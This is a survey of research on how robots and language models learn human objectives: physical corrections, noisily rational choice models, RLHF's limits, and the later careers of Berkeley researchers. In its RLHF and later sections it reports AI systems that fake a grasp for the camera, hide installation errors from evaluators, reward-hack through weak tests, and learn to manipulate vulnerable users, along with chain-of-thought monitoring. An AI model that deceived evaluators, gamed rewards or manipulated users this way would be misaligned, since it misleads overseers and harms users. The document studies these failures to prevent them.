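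Keeping track of uncertainty about θ doesn't solve this, because the robot can only spread its probability over the explanations it has. Bobu and colleagues had the robot check whether any of those explanations was good enough. They assumed that people don't waste effort. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so if the person had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it down.

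The robot therefore computes u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of joints, and β is the reliability parameter from the noisily rational formula. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the person's push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β is 7/(2 × 1) = 3.5, and she was probably correcting that feature. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of only 2, β is 7/(2 × 8), or about 0.44, and she probably had something else in mind. The robot turns β into a probability that the correction is relevant, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It updates θ as before when that probability is near one, and hardly at all when it is near zero.

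To obtain those recordings, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature while the arm carried a cup without learning. They then calculated β for each push, both for a robot that had that feature and for one that lacked it. The values were significantly higher when the robot had the feature. Irrelevant pushes also noticeably changed the robot's other features, so a robot that treated every push as relevant would have learned from them.

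They then tested the method while the robot was learning, again with 12 people. When the robot lacked the feature that participants were correcting, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but didn't think it understood or completed the task better. This makes sense because the method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't help it identify what the person wanted.

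In later methods, when a robot detects that its features are incomplete, it asks the person to guide the arm through a few short motions that illustrate the missing feature, and then learns how much weight to give it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to complete demonstrations. The robot estimates θ and β together. If every θ requires a low β to explain what the person did, the robot's model is probably missing something.

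They acknowledged that a wrong model can still fit a person's behavior fairly well, and the robot will then mistake the misfit for slight clumsiness by the person. This happens more often when the robot can represent more objectives, because any single correction is likely to fit one of them. Only a large and varied set of corrections will show that no objective fits them all. This complicates Russell's reply to Yudkowsky that good designers would avoid ruling out what people actually want. A broader set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the right one, but if it doesn't, the robot will take longer to detect the problem.

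### Do people correct robots as the model assumes?

The 2017 model assumes that people correct a robot when it is doing something wrong and that they weigh the benefit against the effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this at Yale with 60 people, who each watched an arm put 64 colored shapes into holes and corrected it when they saw fit. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the other half. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script.

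People tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed and to give the competent one corrections that it didn't need. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and correct the incompetent one too often. Under the update rule, an unnecessary correction shifts weights that were already right. The finding also matters for the off-switch game, because people who analyze the game usually choose a person's error rates without asking whether those rates depend on the robot's record.

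The assumption about effort was better supported. People who put more physical effort into a correction made it more precise, which Wang and colleagues considered the first empirical support for a trade-off between effort and precision.

Another assumption is that each push is separate evidence. Someone might push a cup outward to get it around a laptop and then pull it back in, and each push would be misleading by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method for interpreting connected corrections together.

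The rule also ignores the moments when nobody touches the arm. With no push, the intended path equals the planned one and the weights don't change, even though a person who watches without intervening is probably fairly satisfied. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, by Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald (2026), uses this information. Its method compares the corrected motion with the motion it replaced, and earlier moments with later ones before the person stepped in. It assumes that the person thought the robot's behavior was getting worse over that time.

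In a set of 876 corrections from 120 people, comparisons with the replaced motion were especially good for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons from before the intervention were good for predicting when the person would intervene. Combining them worked well for both tasks, including for people whose data the system had not trained on.

### Where the ideas came from

CHAI presented the 2017 paper as the work of one of its principal investigators in *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017). Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force each paid for part of the work. The model resembles an assistance game because only the person knows θ.

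The 22 references in Bajcsy and colleagues' 2017 paper cover robot control, shared control, motion planning, cognitive science and IRL, including Russell's paper with Ng and Abbeel's with Ng. None is about assistance games or other alignment theory, although Dragan had co-written the CIRL paper a year earlier. The researchers say they build on work in which a robot infers where a person wants the arm to go. That work included Javdani's 2015 POMDP for shared control, so the Berkeley group could have reached the 2017 model without CIRL. The four researchers did make the connection in a footnote to their 2021 article, describing a CIRL game as the most general formulation of the problem.

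The paper was mainly a collaboration between two kinds of roboticist. Losey and O'Malley were at Rice University in Houston. Losey was a doctoral student in mechanical engineering who visited Dragan's laboratory from May to August 2017, according to Nash's (2018) podcast page, *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, which shares the paper's title. He and O'Malley also worked on bending a robot's path in response to a push, and the 2021 article credits that work for the step that turns a push into an intended path. The visit is a good example of collaboration across backgrounds, but neither background was alignment theory.

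The 2018 paper on missing features is better evidence that the two fields influenced each other. Bobu and colleagues cite the Berkeley paper on robot obedience when they introduce their problem, and cite inverse reward design as another way to learn objectives. Milli's warning system used a simulated person's orders to look for missing features, while Bobu and colleagues detected a similar gap from the forces real people applied to a real arm. They took the idea of adjusting β from robotics research by Fisac, Bajcsy, Dragan and others on predicting how people move.

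Fisac had also worked on assistance games, and Dragan co-wrote the obedience paper. Either of them could therefore have brought the idea from one field to the other, whether or not the rest of the center was involved.

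## One model for many kinds of human feedback

When Berkeley researchers had a robot learn from a demonstration, a push on its arm or a written reward, they used almost the same exponential formula each time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explained why it fits all three cases. A person giving feedback chooses among things she could do, and she tends to choose options that lead to behavior she likes. The comparisons developers use in RLHF fit this description too. The robotics work and the training of language models therefore share a mathematical basis, and a weakness wherever people don't choose this way.

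### Options and the behavior they lead to

To interpret a piece of feedback, a designer first lists the options the person had, which Jeon and colleagues call the choice set C. The designer then links each option to a path the robot could take. A reward function r can score a path but not a sentence or the press of a button, so this link, written ψ, translates one into the other. The probability that the person picks option c is

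P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β is again the person's reliability. If an option could lead to several paths, the formula uses their average reward. After the person chooses, the robot updates its belief about r using Bayes' rule.

| Feedback | Options the person had | Robot behavior linked to each option |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | That path |
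| Comparison | The two paths she saw | That path |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Written reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Stop and stay still, or finish the planned path |

The off-switch game covered a single decision, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to a whole motion. Suppose the owner of a gardening robot switches it off as its saw approaches the apple tree. She could have let it continue, so the robot learns that she prefers a motion that stops there to the one it had planned. Once it is running again, it can use this in other gardens.

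For a spoken instruction, C contains the other instructions the person might have given. A robot that stands still obeys the order "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. In an example from earlier work by Rohin Shah, Abbeel, Dragan and others, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet looks as if no one has walked on it, the people who live there have probably avoided it, so the robot should too.

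The designer has to guess most of these choice sets, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. For example, if the owner couldn't reach the saw's switch, she never had the option of stopping it, and the robot would be wrong to treat her inaction as approval.

### Where the exponential comes from

Psychologists and economists already used this formula to model choices. Jeon and colleagues derived it from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, but the noisily rational pattern has the greatest entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. In the supermarket example, a shopper with a β of 0.2 per minute joins the slower queue 27% of the time and so loses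 an average of about 1.3 minutes per visit.

The derivation makes the formula a sensible default for an observer who knows only how large someone's errors are, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way. An observer who also knew that the shopper always underestimates the wait in queues with full trolleys would have reason to use a different model.

### Several kinds of feedback at once

Each type of feedback gives a probability that depends on the same r, so a robot can multiply the probabilities, using a separate β for each type. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. Of 1,371 possible sets of weights, a written reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many, but some of the remaining sets still produced bad paths in two new environments. Adding one improved path and one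 comparison left only sets that gave the right path in all four environments. The researchers assumed error-free feedback, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't test it on people.

In simulations on 25 × 25 grids, they also had a program choose which type of feedback to request. Demonstrations were most informative early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Two earlier teams, one working on Atari games and the other on robot motion, had chosen that order by hand. Language model developers follow a similar order when they train a model to imitate good answers before starting RLHF.

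Multiplying the probabilities assumes that all the feedback comes from the same underlying reward. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the Berkeley engineer Dorsa Sadigh warned that the preferences people express in comparisons may differ from the reward they would pursue in practice. For example, a person might prefer the more cautious of two driving videos but still drive fast when late for work.

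### The two-option case

In RLHF, a person typically sees two answers and picks the better one. If their rewards are r₁ and r₂, the general formula becomes

P(first answer) = exp(βr₁) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr₁) gives

P(first answer) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))]

With β = 1 and a reward difference of 2, this is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Two equally good answers give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

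RLHF applies the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the answers people picked. Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to score answers so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The training penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network scores one answer 2 points above another, the penalty is 0.13 when the person agrees and 2.13 when she doesn't. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

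Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is any good. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so developers can't tell from comparisons alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

### Two papers in the summer of 2017

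*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive maneuver or give it a numerical score, but they can say which of two maneuvers they prefer. The reward was a weighted sum of five hand-written features: staying on the road, keeping to the lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. After each answer, the algorithm designed a new pair of trajectories to rule out, in expectation, as many of the remaining weights as possible.

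With a simulated user who never erred, this method came closer to the true weights than choosing questions at random or from a fixed list. Sadigh also describes a study in which people answered ten questions each, then preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that people could personalize a car this way. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the features and the simulator. Starting all the participants from the same reference weights may also have contributed.

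RLHF for language models grew out of a method published in June 2017, a month before Sadigh's conference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced hand-written features with a neural network that learned the reward directly from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement, and a reward function for it would have been hard to write.

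They had to keep collecting comparisons while the agent learned. When they collected all of them at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model captured only part of the goal, much as Alice's reward for her robot did in the lava example.

Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) and collect feedback much as Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli did in 2012. For the choice formula, they cite statisticians and psychologists of the 1950s, including Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the namesakes of the two-option version. They don't cite Sadigh's paper, which is unsurprising given the dates, or a 2016 workshop paper by Rachel Holladay, Dragan and others that had already applied the formula to comparisons of robot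 motion. Sadigh and colleagues describe their method as building on label ranking, an existing area of machine learning.

Berkeley's work on learning from comparisons developed alongside the work that became RLHF, and both drew on older research. Jeon and colleagues later described Holladay's, Sadigh's and Christiano's papers one after another, which could suggest that each led to the next, but the references don't support that.

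Other Berkeley research did reach Christiano and colleagues. They cite Russell among the people worried about misaligned objectives, and his work with Ng on IRL as the approach to use when people can demonstrate a task. They also say their method could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the person may only state preferences, but the algorithm doesn't depend on this interpretation. The most concrete contribution was TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm Abbeel had co-written, which they used to train their simulated robots. It came from Berkeley's work on reinforcement learning, not from its work on human-robot interaction or assistance games.

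In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit Christiano's paper with popularizing the standard method. They trace the underlying idea to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers people's goals from their behavior. Dragan, Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell are among the co-authors, so by then the Berkeley researchers were contributing to the critique of RLHF. Jeon and colleagues had thanked Christiano for comments on their 2020 paper. In *Sources of human feedback*, a robotics lecture at Carnegie Mellon, Bajcsy uses Jeon and colleagues' framework to connect physical corrections with other kinds of feedback, and lists RLHF as the topic of a coming class.

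### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The two-option formula predicts that people almost never choose wrongly when one option is much better. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. When the reward difference between two clips is 10, the original formula predicts that people choose the better clip 99.995% of the time, and the adjusted version predicts 95%.

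Consistent mistakes do more damage than random slips, which tend to cancel out over many answers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who plans only a few steps ahead on a grid. She walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one farther away. A robot that models her as noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is nearly as large as the distant one. In simulations of random decision problems and of a car, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the person's irrationality. Some kinds of irrationality even helped a robot that modeled them correctly.

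*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a 2022 paper that Laidlaw worked on before AssistanceZero, states the problem more generally. If the noisily rational formula can't explain what people do when the observer knows their reward, the observer can't use it to infer the correct reward from their behavior. The paper proposes an alternative model that assigns probabilities to whole ways of behaving, so a robot that sees a person make an unusual mistake can expect her to make it again. This model predicted people's behavior better in the paper's experiments, which didn't test whether it also leads to better inferences about reward.

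The best defense of the standard formula is that researchers have often used it with the wrong β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisily rational model with a learned β can approximate many known biases, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. To see why overestimating β is harmful, suppose a robot starts out assuming that a person is equally likely to value option A one point more than option B or one point less. If she picks A, the robot becomes 73% confident that she prefers A if it assumes a β of 1, and 99.3% confident if it assumes a β of 5. If her real β is 1, she picks the option she values less 27% of the time, so a robot that assumes a β of 5 will be 99.3% confident in the wrong answer 27% of the time.

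This may explain part of the damage in the 2021 simulations, where the robot always assumed a β of 10. But learning β isn't straightforward, because doubling it has the same effect on predicted choices as doubling the rewards. Researchers have to fix the scale of the rewards or observe some choices for which they already know the rewards. Learning people's biases from data has also had mixed results, according to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022).

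### What a comparison leaves out

Feedback from a person who makes no random errors can still produce an inaccurate reward model. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values actions of type A at 1. She values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. If she always picks the action she values more, she picks A 60% of the time, although her average valuation of B is 4. A reward model that gives each type a single score, with β = 1, will rate A about 0.4 points above B. Under this model, choosing B 40% of the time implies that the two types are nearly equal in value, even though she valued B at 10 and A at 1 whenever she chose B.

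The same thing happens when evaluators disagree. If 60% like short answers and 40% like long ones, a reward model that fits one score to everyone learns a slight preference for short answers and treats the minority's opinion as error. Casper and colleagues cite studies of RLHF in which evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. They classify the problem of such disagreement as a fundamental limitation, meaning that developers would need something other than RLHF to overcome it fully.

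Evaluators can also miss errors when a task is hard. In one study, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. An evaluator who consistently misses an error rewards answers that contain it, and no value of β corrects for that.

### Judging what one can't see

In another of Casper and colleagues' examples, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, because from that angle it looked to the evaluators like a grasp. They may have chosen perfectly rationally between the two images they saw, but the images didn't show whether the hand was touching anything.

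*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) also models what the evaluator believes about the things she can't see. In one example, a software agent installs a driver and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages, so if the log is empty, either everything worked or the agent hid a failure. The model includes the probability that the evaluator suspects a hidden error.

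Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 to her and a failed one −1, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure. She then values an empty log at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5, which is 4.5 more than a visible failure. With β = 1, she prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 99% of the time, so training on her choices would teach the agent to hide errors.

Suspicion helps only partly. If she thinks half of all empty logs hide a failure, she values them at 1.5 and still prefers the hidden failure 92% of the time. She also values an honest success at only 1.5 instead of 4, because its log is empty too. The noisily rational formula describes all these choices correctly. The reward model is wrong because it is trained as if she were judging what the agent did, when she was judging what she thought it had done. Developers could correct for this if they knew her beliefs,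 but she may be more suspicious of some empty logs than of others.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments with people have also found problems with the noisily rational model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 Minecraft study, it predicted players badly even though the researchers knew what reward the players were working for. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* warns against using the model to infer rewards when it predicts people badly even with a known reward.

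Under Jeon's framework, the choice set can include making no correction, which a robot can treat as a choice to let it continue. But in the Yale experiment on corrections that Wang and colleagues published the same year, participants often withheld corrections that the robot needed, so their inaction was poor evidence that they approved.

The framework is still useful for designing new methods. Wang and Fitzgerald's 2026 method, which predicted people's goals well, relies partly on treating a physical correction as a comparison between two motions, as Jeon and colleagues described.

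## Researchers who moved to the alignment of language models

Several people who wrote the Berkeley papers on robots and human feedback now work on language models. Some of their later work builds directly on assistance games. Much of the rest uses ordinary machine learning methods, and it is often hard to tell whether robotics influenced it.

### Hadfield-Menell and goals that change

Hadfield-Menell came to alignment from robotics. He did his master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who both work on robot planning, and began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, three years before CHAI opened. He worked on motion planning, first in simulation and later on real robots, before he turned to AI safety under the joint supervision of Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He was due to join the MIT faculty in July 2021. *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a Boston University profile from September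 2026, lists him as an associate professor at MIT. He runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, part of the Embodied Intelligence Group in MIT's computer science laboratory.

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, he said that having built and trained many robots helped him teach them, because he could guess what mistakes they would make in their inferences. Five years earlier, he and his co-authors had predicted that experienced users would start to teach this way. His experience fits the prediction, although he is not a typical user.

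He also compared two ways of teaching a robot in a maze. In one, a person walks to the places she likes and the robot learns from that. In the other, she and the robot agree on a code in which each sequence of moves stands for a set of preferences. The code can convey far more, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, there is no limit to how badly it may behave. Demonstration is safer because the robot only has to assume that people roughly do what they want.

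Ordinary language is also a code, and language models already know its conventions, so it is more practical for people to state their goals in words. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend CIRL to conversations. Hadfield-Menell is one of its four authors, as is Andreea Bobu, who had worked at Berkeley on robots that lack a feature they need to represent what a person wants.

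In CIRL, the person's goal is a fixed parameter θ, drawn from a set that the robot knows beforehand. This doesn't describe someone who asks an assistant to buy cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions only when asked that it can't contain dairy. Ma and colleagues replaced θ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

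Nobody can list every goal a person might express, so the usual methods for solving POMDPs don't work here. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), approximates the inference with a language model. After each exchange, the model suggests new sets of goals and drops those that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely, given the conversation.

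GOOD converts these judgments into probabilities by awarding points. The more likely set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. In a tie, each gets one win point if the model rates them equally likely, or one loss point if it rates them equally unlikely. Suppose the set "vanilla, no dairy" beats one rival, ties with a second as equally likely, and loses to a third. It has three win points and two loss points, so its estimated win rate is 3/5.

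The method also uses the variance of a beta distribution to measure how reliable the estimate is. Here the variance is 0.04. With thirty win points and twenty loss points, the estimate would still be 3/5, but the variance would fall to about 0.005. GOOD treats a set of goals as likely only if its estimate is high enough and its variance is low enough. The assistant also receives the sets that fell short, so it can ask about them.

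Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, and found that it followed users' intentions better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. An earlier version of the paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, covered only the first two tasks, and human evaluators and language models both judged GOOD to be better. The researchers don't claim that the method is optimal or that its beliefs converge.

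The users in these tests were simulations based on written profiles. *Humility by Design*, an article by Schmidt Sciences, which funded the research, reports that people in the experiments rarely began with a complete plan. If those people were simulated, how often they began with one depends on how the researchers set up the simulation and isn't evidence about real shoppers.

Letting goals change also creates a problem that CIRL doesn't have. An assistant that maximized the number of satisfied goals could do well by talking the shopper into wanting several things that are easy to find. GOOD only prompts existing language models, so it isn't trained on that reward, but a system trained on that reward might learn to do this.

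GOOD clearly applies an idea about assistance to language models, since Ma and colleagues start from the CIRL game and change one part of it. It draws less on robotics, because the household robot exists only in a simulation that the assistant operates through text, and the method consists of prompts and a simple statistical model.

Assistance games are only part of the work of Hadfield-Menell's group. On his MIT page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he describes work on the internals of AI models, learning from human feedback, and the social structures needed to oversee AI. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* includes 2025 papers on the misuse of video deepfakes, the risks of models that anyone can download, and unreliable tests of cultural alignment. These subjects have no obvious connection with robotics.

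### Shah's route through program synthesis

Rohin Shah learned about assistance from roboticists, though he started in another field. He began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, working on program synthesis, in which software writes programs from a description of what they should do. According to CHAI, he joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building aligned AI was important. He then worked on systems that help a person without knowing at first what she wants, and wrote papers with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and later joined DeepMind, where he leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

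One of the team's projects deals with reward hacks that take several steps. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model to optimize only the immediate result of each step, while an overseer judges whether the step is likely to be useful later. Shah and Sebastian Farquhar developed the project's initial goals and plan, and Shah advised on experimental design.

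Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. An overseer also scores the tests. The program passes thorough tests half the time and weak tests every time.

| Tests | Overseer's score | Expected points for passing | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

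Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for everything that follows, so the model learns to write weak tests. MONA trains the first step on the overseer's score alone, so the model learns to write thorough tests. If the overseer couldn't tell weak tests from thorough ones and gave both 0.8, ordinary training would favor weak tests by 1.8 to 1.3, while MONA would favor neither.

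Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a programming task of this kind, on loan applications and in a grid world, and concluded that it can reduce multi-step reward hacking. But if the overseer mistakenly scores weak tests higher than thorough ones, MONA will teach the model to write weak tests. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, add that the model can still learn long plans if the overseer can foresee their benefits. It would miss good plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

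MONA takes little from assistance games. It only changes how far ahead the model looks, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, and doesn't make the model uncertain about what the overseer wants. Inverse reward design had also addressed reward hacking, but by 2025 so many researchers were working on the problem that Shah's interest in it can't be traced to Berkeley.

Some of the team's other work is closer to human-robot interaction (HRI). In one project, people used an AI system to help them check facts in AI-written answers. The evidence it found helped them a lot, but when they also saw its reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much and became less accurate. HRI researchers also study how people respond to a machine's apparent confidence, but Shah and Farquhar describe the project in terms of human-computer interaction, a neighboring field, and don't mention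 robotics.

The team also studies chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers. Overseers can read this text for signs of misbehavior. Shah and Farquhar argue that when a task is too hard for the model to do without reasoning in writing, the text must contain relevant information. The team separately measures whether people can understand that information, which it calls "legibility", the word Dragan used for robot motion.

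The resemblance is limited. Dragan designed her robots to be legible, while language models reason in readable text mostly because they learned from human writing. Shah and Farquhar are concerned that applying training directly to that text could make it less legible. The robots in the legibility experiments also had no reason to hide their goals, but a misaligned language model might.

For years, Shah's team preferred approaches that might work for superhuman AI and avoided working on the day-to-day priorities for Gemini, Google's main language model. By July 2026, the team had changed its approach. Shah and Farquhar now expect current models to be fairly similar to the future systems that will speed up AI research, so better alignment in today's models may carry over to those systems. Part of the team therefore works closely with the engineers who train Gemini.

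### Dragan on what to optimize

Dragan had the longest career in robotics of the three. After her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, she founded a laboratory for human-robot interaction at Berkeley, and later worked on self-driving cars at Waymo. By August 2024, when she was a guest on the Google DeepMind podcast episode *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), she led the company's work on AI safety and alignment. As of July 2026, *Anca Dragan*, a profile published by the research organization FAR.AI, listed her as a director there and still an associate professor at Berkeley.

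Dragan described the connection between these jobs in the abstract of *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference in July 2025. She wrote that her work had always involved improving some measure of performance, from the motion of a robot arm to the behavior of Gemini, but that she cared more about what the measure should be. This concern began as an intuition in graduate school and became a central pursuit of her Berkeley laboratory, and she found the experience useful in making Gemini safe.

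Dragan's earlier work supports part of this account, though she wrote it when AI safety was already her job, and people often find a common thread in their careers afterwards. Her 2013 research on legible motion changed what a robot optimizes, and she co-wrote the CIRL paper eight years before the podcast. This work shows that her interest in objectives was real and long-standing, but not that it made her better at aligning language models than someone with a different background.

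Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Anca Dragan* quotes a Berkeley article in which Dragan says that "every problem is an assistance problem", which essentially means understanding people better in computational terms. That describes her Berkeley research well, but covers only part of the work at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar also describe systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, which can limit the harm a model does whether or not it has learned what people want. For their overall vision, they recommend *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper that Dragan co-wrote.

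Her research with Cassidy Laidlaw is more closely connected to her work at Berkeley. Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Dragan published a paper on reward hacking in 2025, after Dragan had moved to Google DeepMind (ML Anthology, *Laidlaw, Cassidy*). In a 2025 talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explained that reward hacking happens when a proxy is reasonable for a familiar range of behavior, but pursuing it takes the system outside that range and makes it worse at the true goal. He proposed a compromise between pursuing the proxy and staying close to the familiar behavior.

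For example, suppose a video site uses viewing time as a proxy for how satisfied its users are.

| Recommendations | Viewing time (proxy) | Satisfaction | Distance from current behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly changed | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Extreme | 20 | 2 | 10 |

A system that maximizes viewing time chooses the extreme recommendations. If it loses λ points for each unit of distance and λ is 1, the three options score 10, 11 and 10, so it makes the slight change, which is also best for users. It makes the same choice whenever λ is between about 0.9 and 2. With a smaller penalty it still chooses the extreme option, and with a larger one it changes nothing.

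Laidlaw reported that his method did better than existing ones in realistic tests. Like inverse reward design, it relies on a written reward mainly for behavior close to what somebody has checked. It doesn't infer what the designer wanted, so it avoids the slow calculation, but it can't be used to choose questions to ask her.

This is probably the best example of continuity in Dragan's later research, but the continuity is with alignment work and doesn't depend on robots. Laidlaw has worked on assistance games, in the AssistanceZero project, and on other ways of training models, in a 2025 paper with Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt on weak supervision.

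### Milli, Carroll and users who can be influenced

Smitha Milli moved from work on robots to work on social media. After writing the paper on robot obedience as an undergraduate, Milli stayed at Berkeley for a doctorate with Dragan and Moritz Hardt. By May 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*, Milli was a research scientist at Meta's FAIR laboratory, studying how AI systems can serve people with different values and how people can govern such systems collectively.

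In an essay on Smitha Milli's page at the Knight First Amendment Institute, Milli, Carroll, Dragan and others examined algorithms that rank posts by how much users engage with them. These algorithms often amplify divisive content and fail to give users what they prefer. A platform that ranks by engagement makes the same kind of mistake as the overly obedient robot in Milli's earlier paper, because it treats each click as an instruction to show more of the same.

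Hadfield-Menell had made a similar point on AXRP, saying that Facebook could measure how much people used the site but not how much they regretted it, so its system lacked a feature that mattered. Several of the Berkeley researchers shared an interest in recommendation systems before they turned to language models. These systems already served huge numbers of people, and the mismatch between what people clicked on and what they wanted was easier to observe than anything a household robot might do.

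Micah Carroll took this concern to language models. He was an intern at CHAI before he began a doctorate with Dragan and Russell. According to Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*, he first worked on improving AI systems' ability to coordinate with people and measuring how recommendation systems manipulate preferences. CIRL rules out such manipulation by assuming that nothing the robot does can change θ. Carroll studied people whose preferences change and whom a machine can influence.

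In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

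This makes the problem hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user and so finding nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how many real users are vulnerable or how easily a model could recognize them.

The research question follows from Carroll's earlier work on people and AI systems. The experiment used standard reinforcement learning. An assistance game would address part of the problem by not rewarding high ratings, but its designers would have to specify whether a goal still counts if the assistant persuaded the user to adopt it.

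By December 2025, Carroll had taken leave from his doctorate and joined OpenAI's safety team, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*. He and Marcus Williams co-wrote *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which provides data and code for measuring how well an overseer can detect misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought. Carroll and Shah ended up working on the same problem at competing companies. The evaluations don't require the model to learn anything about the person it serves.

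## Researchers who stayed in robotics

Other researchers who had worked with Dragan took university posts in robotics. Andrea Bajcsy finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, according to KTH's *Andrea Bajcsy*, and now runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Jaime Fernández Fisac is at Princeton, Andreea Bobu at MIT, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Daniel Brown at the University of Utah. Dylan Losey, now at Virginia Tech, collaborated with the center as a visitor but trained at Rice.

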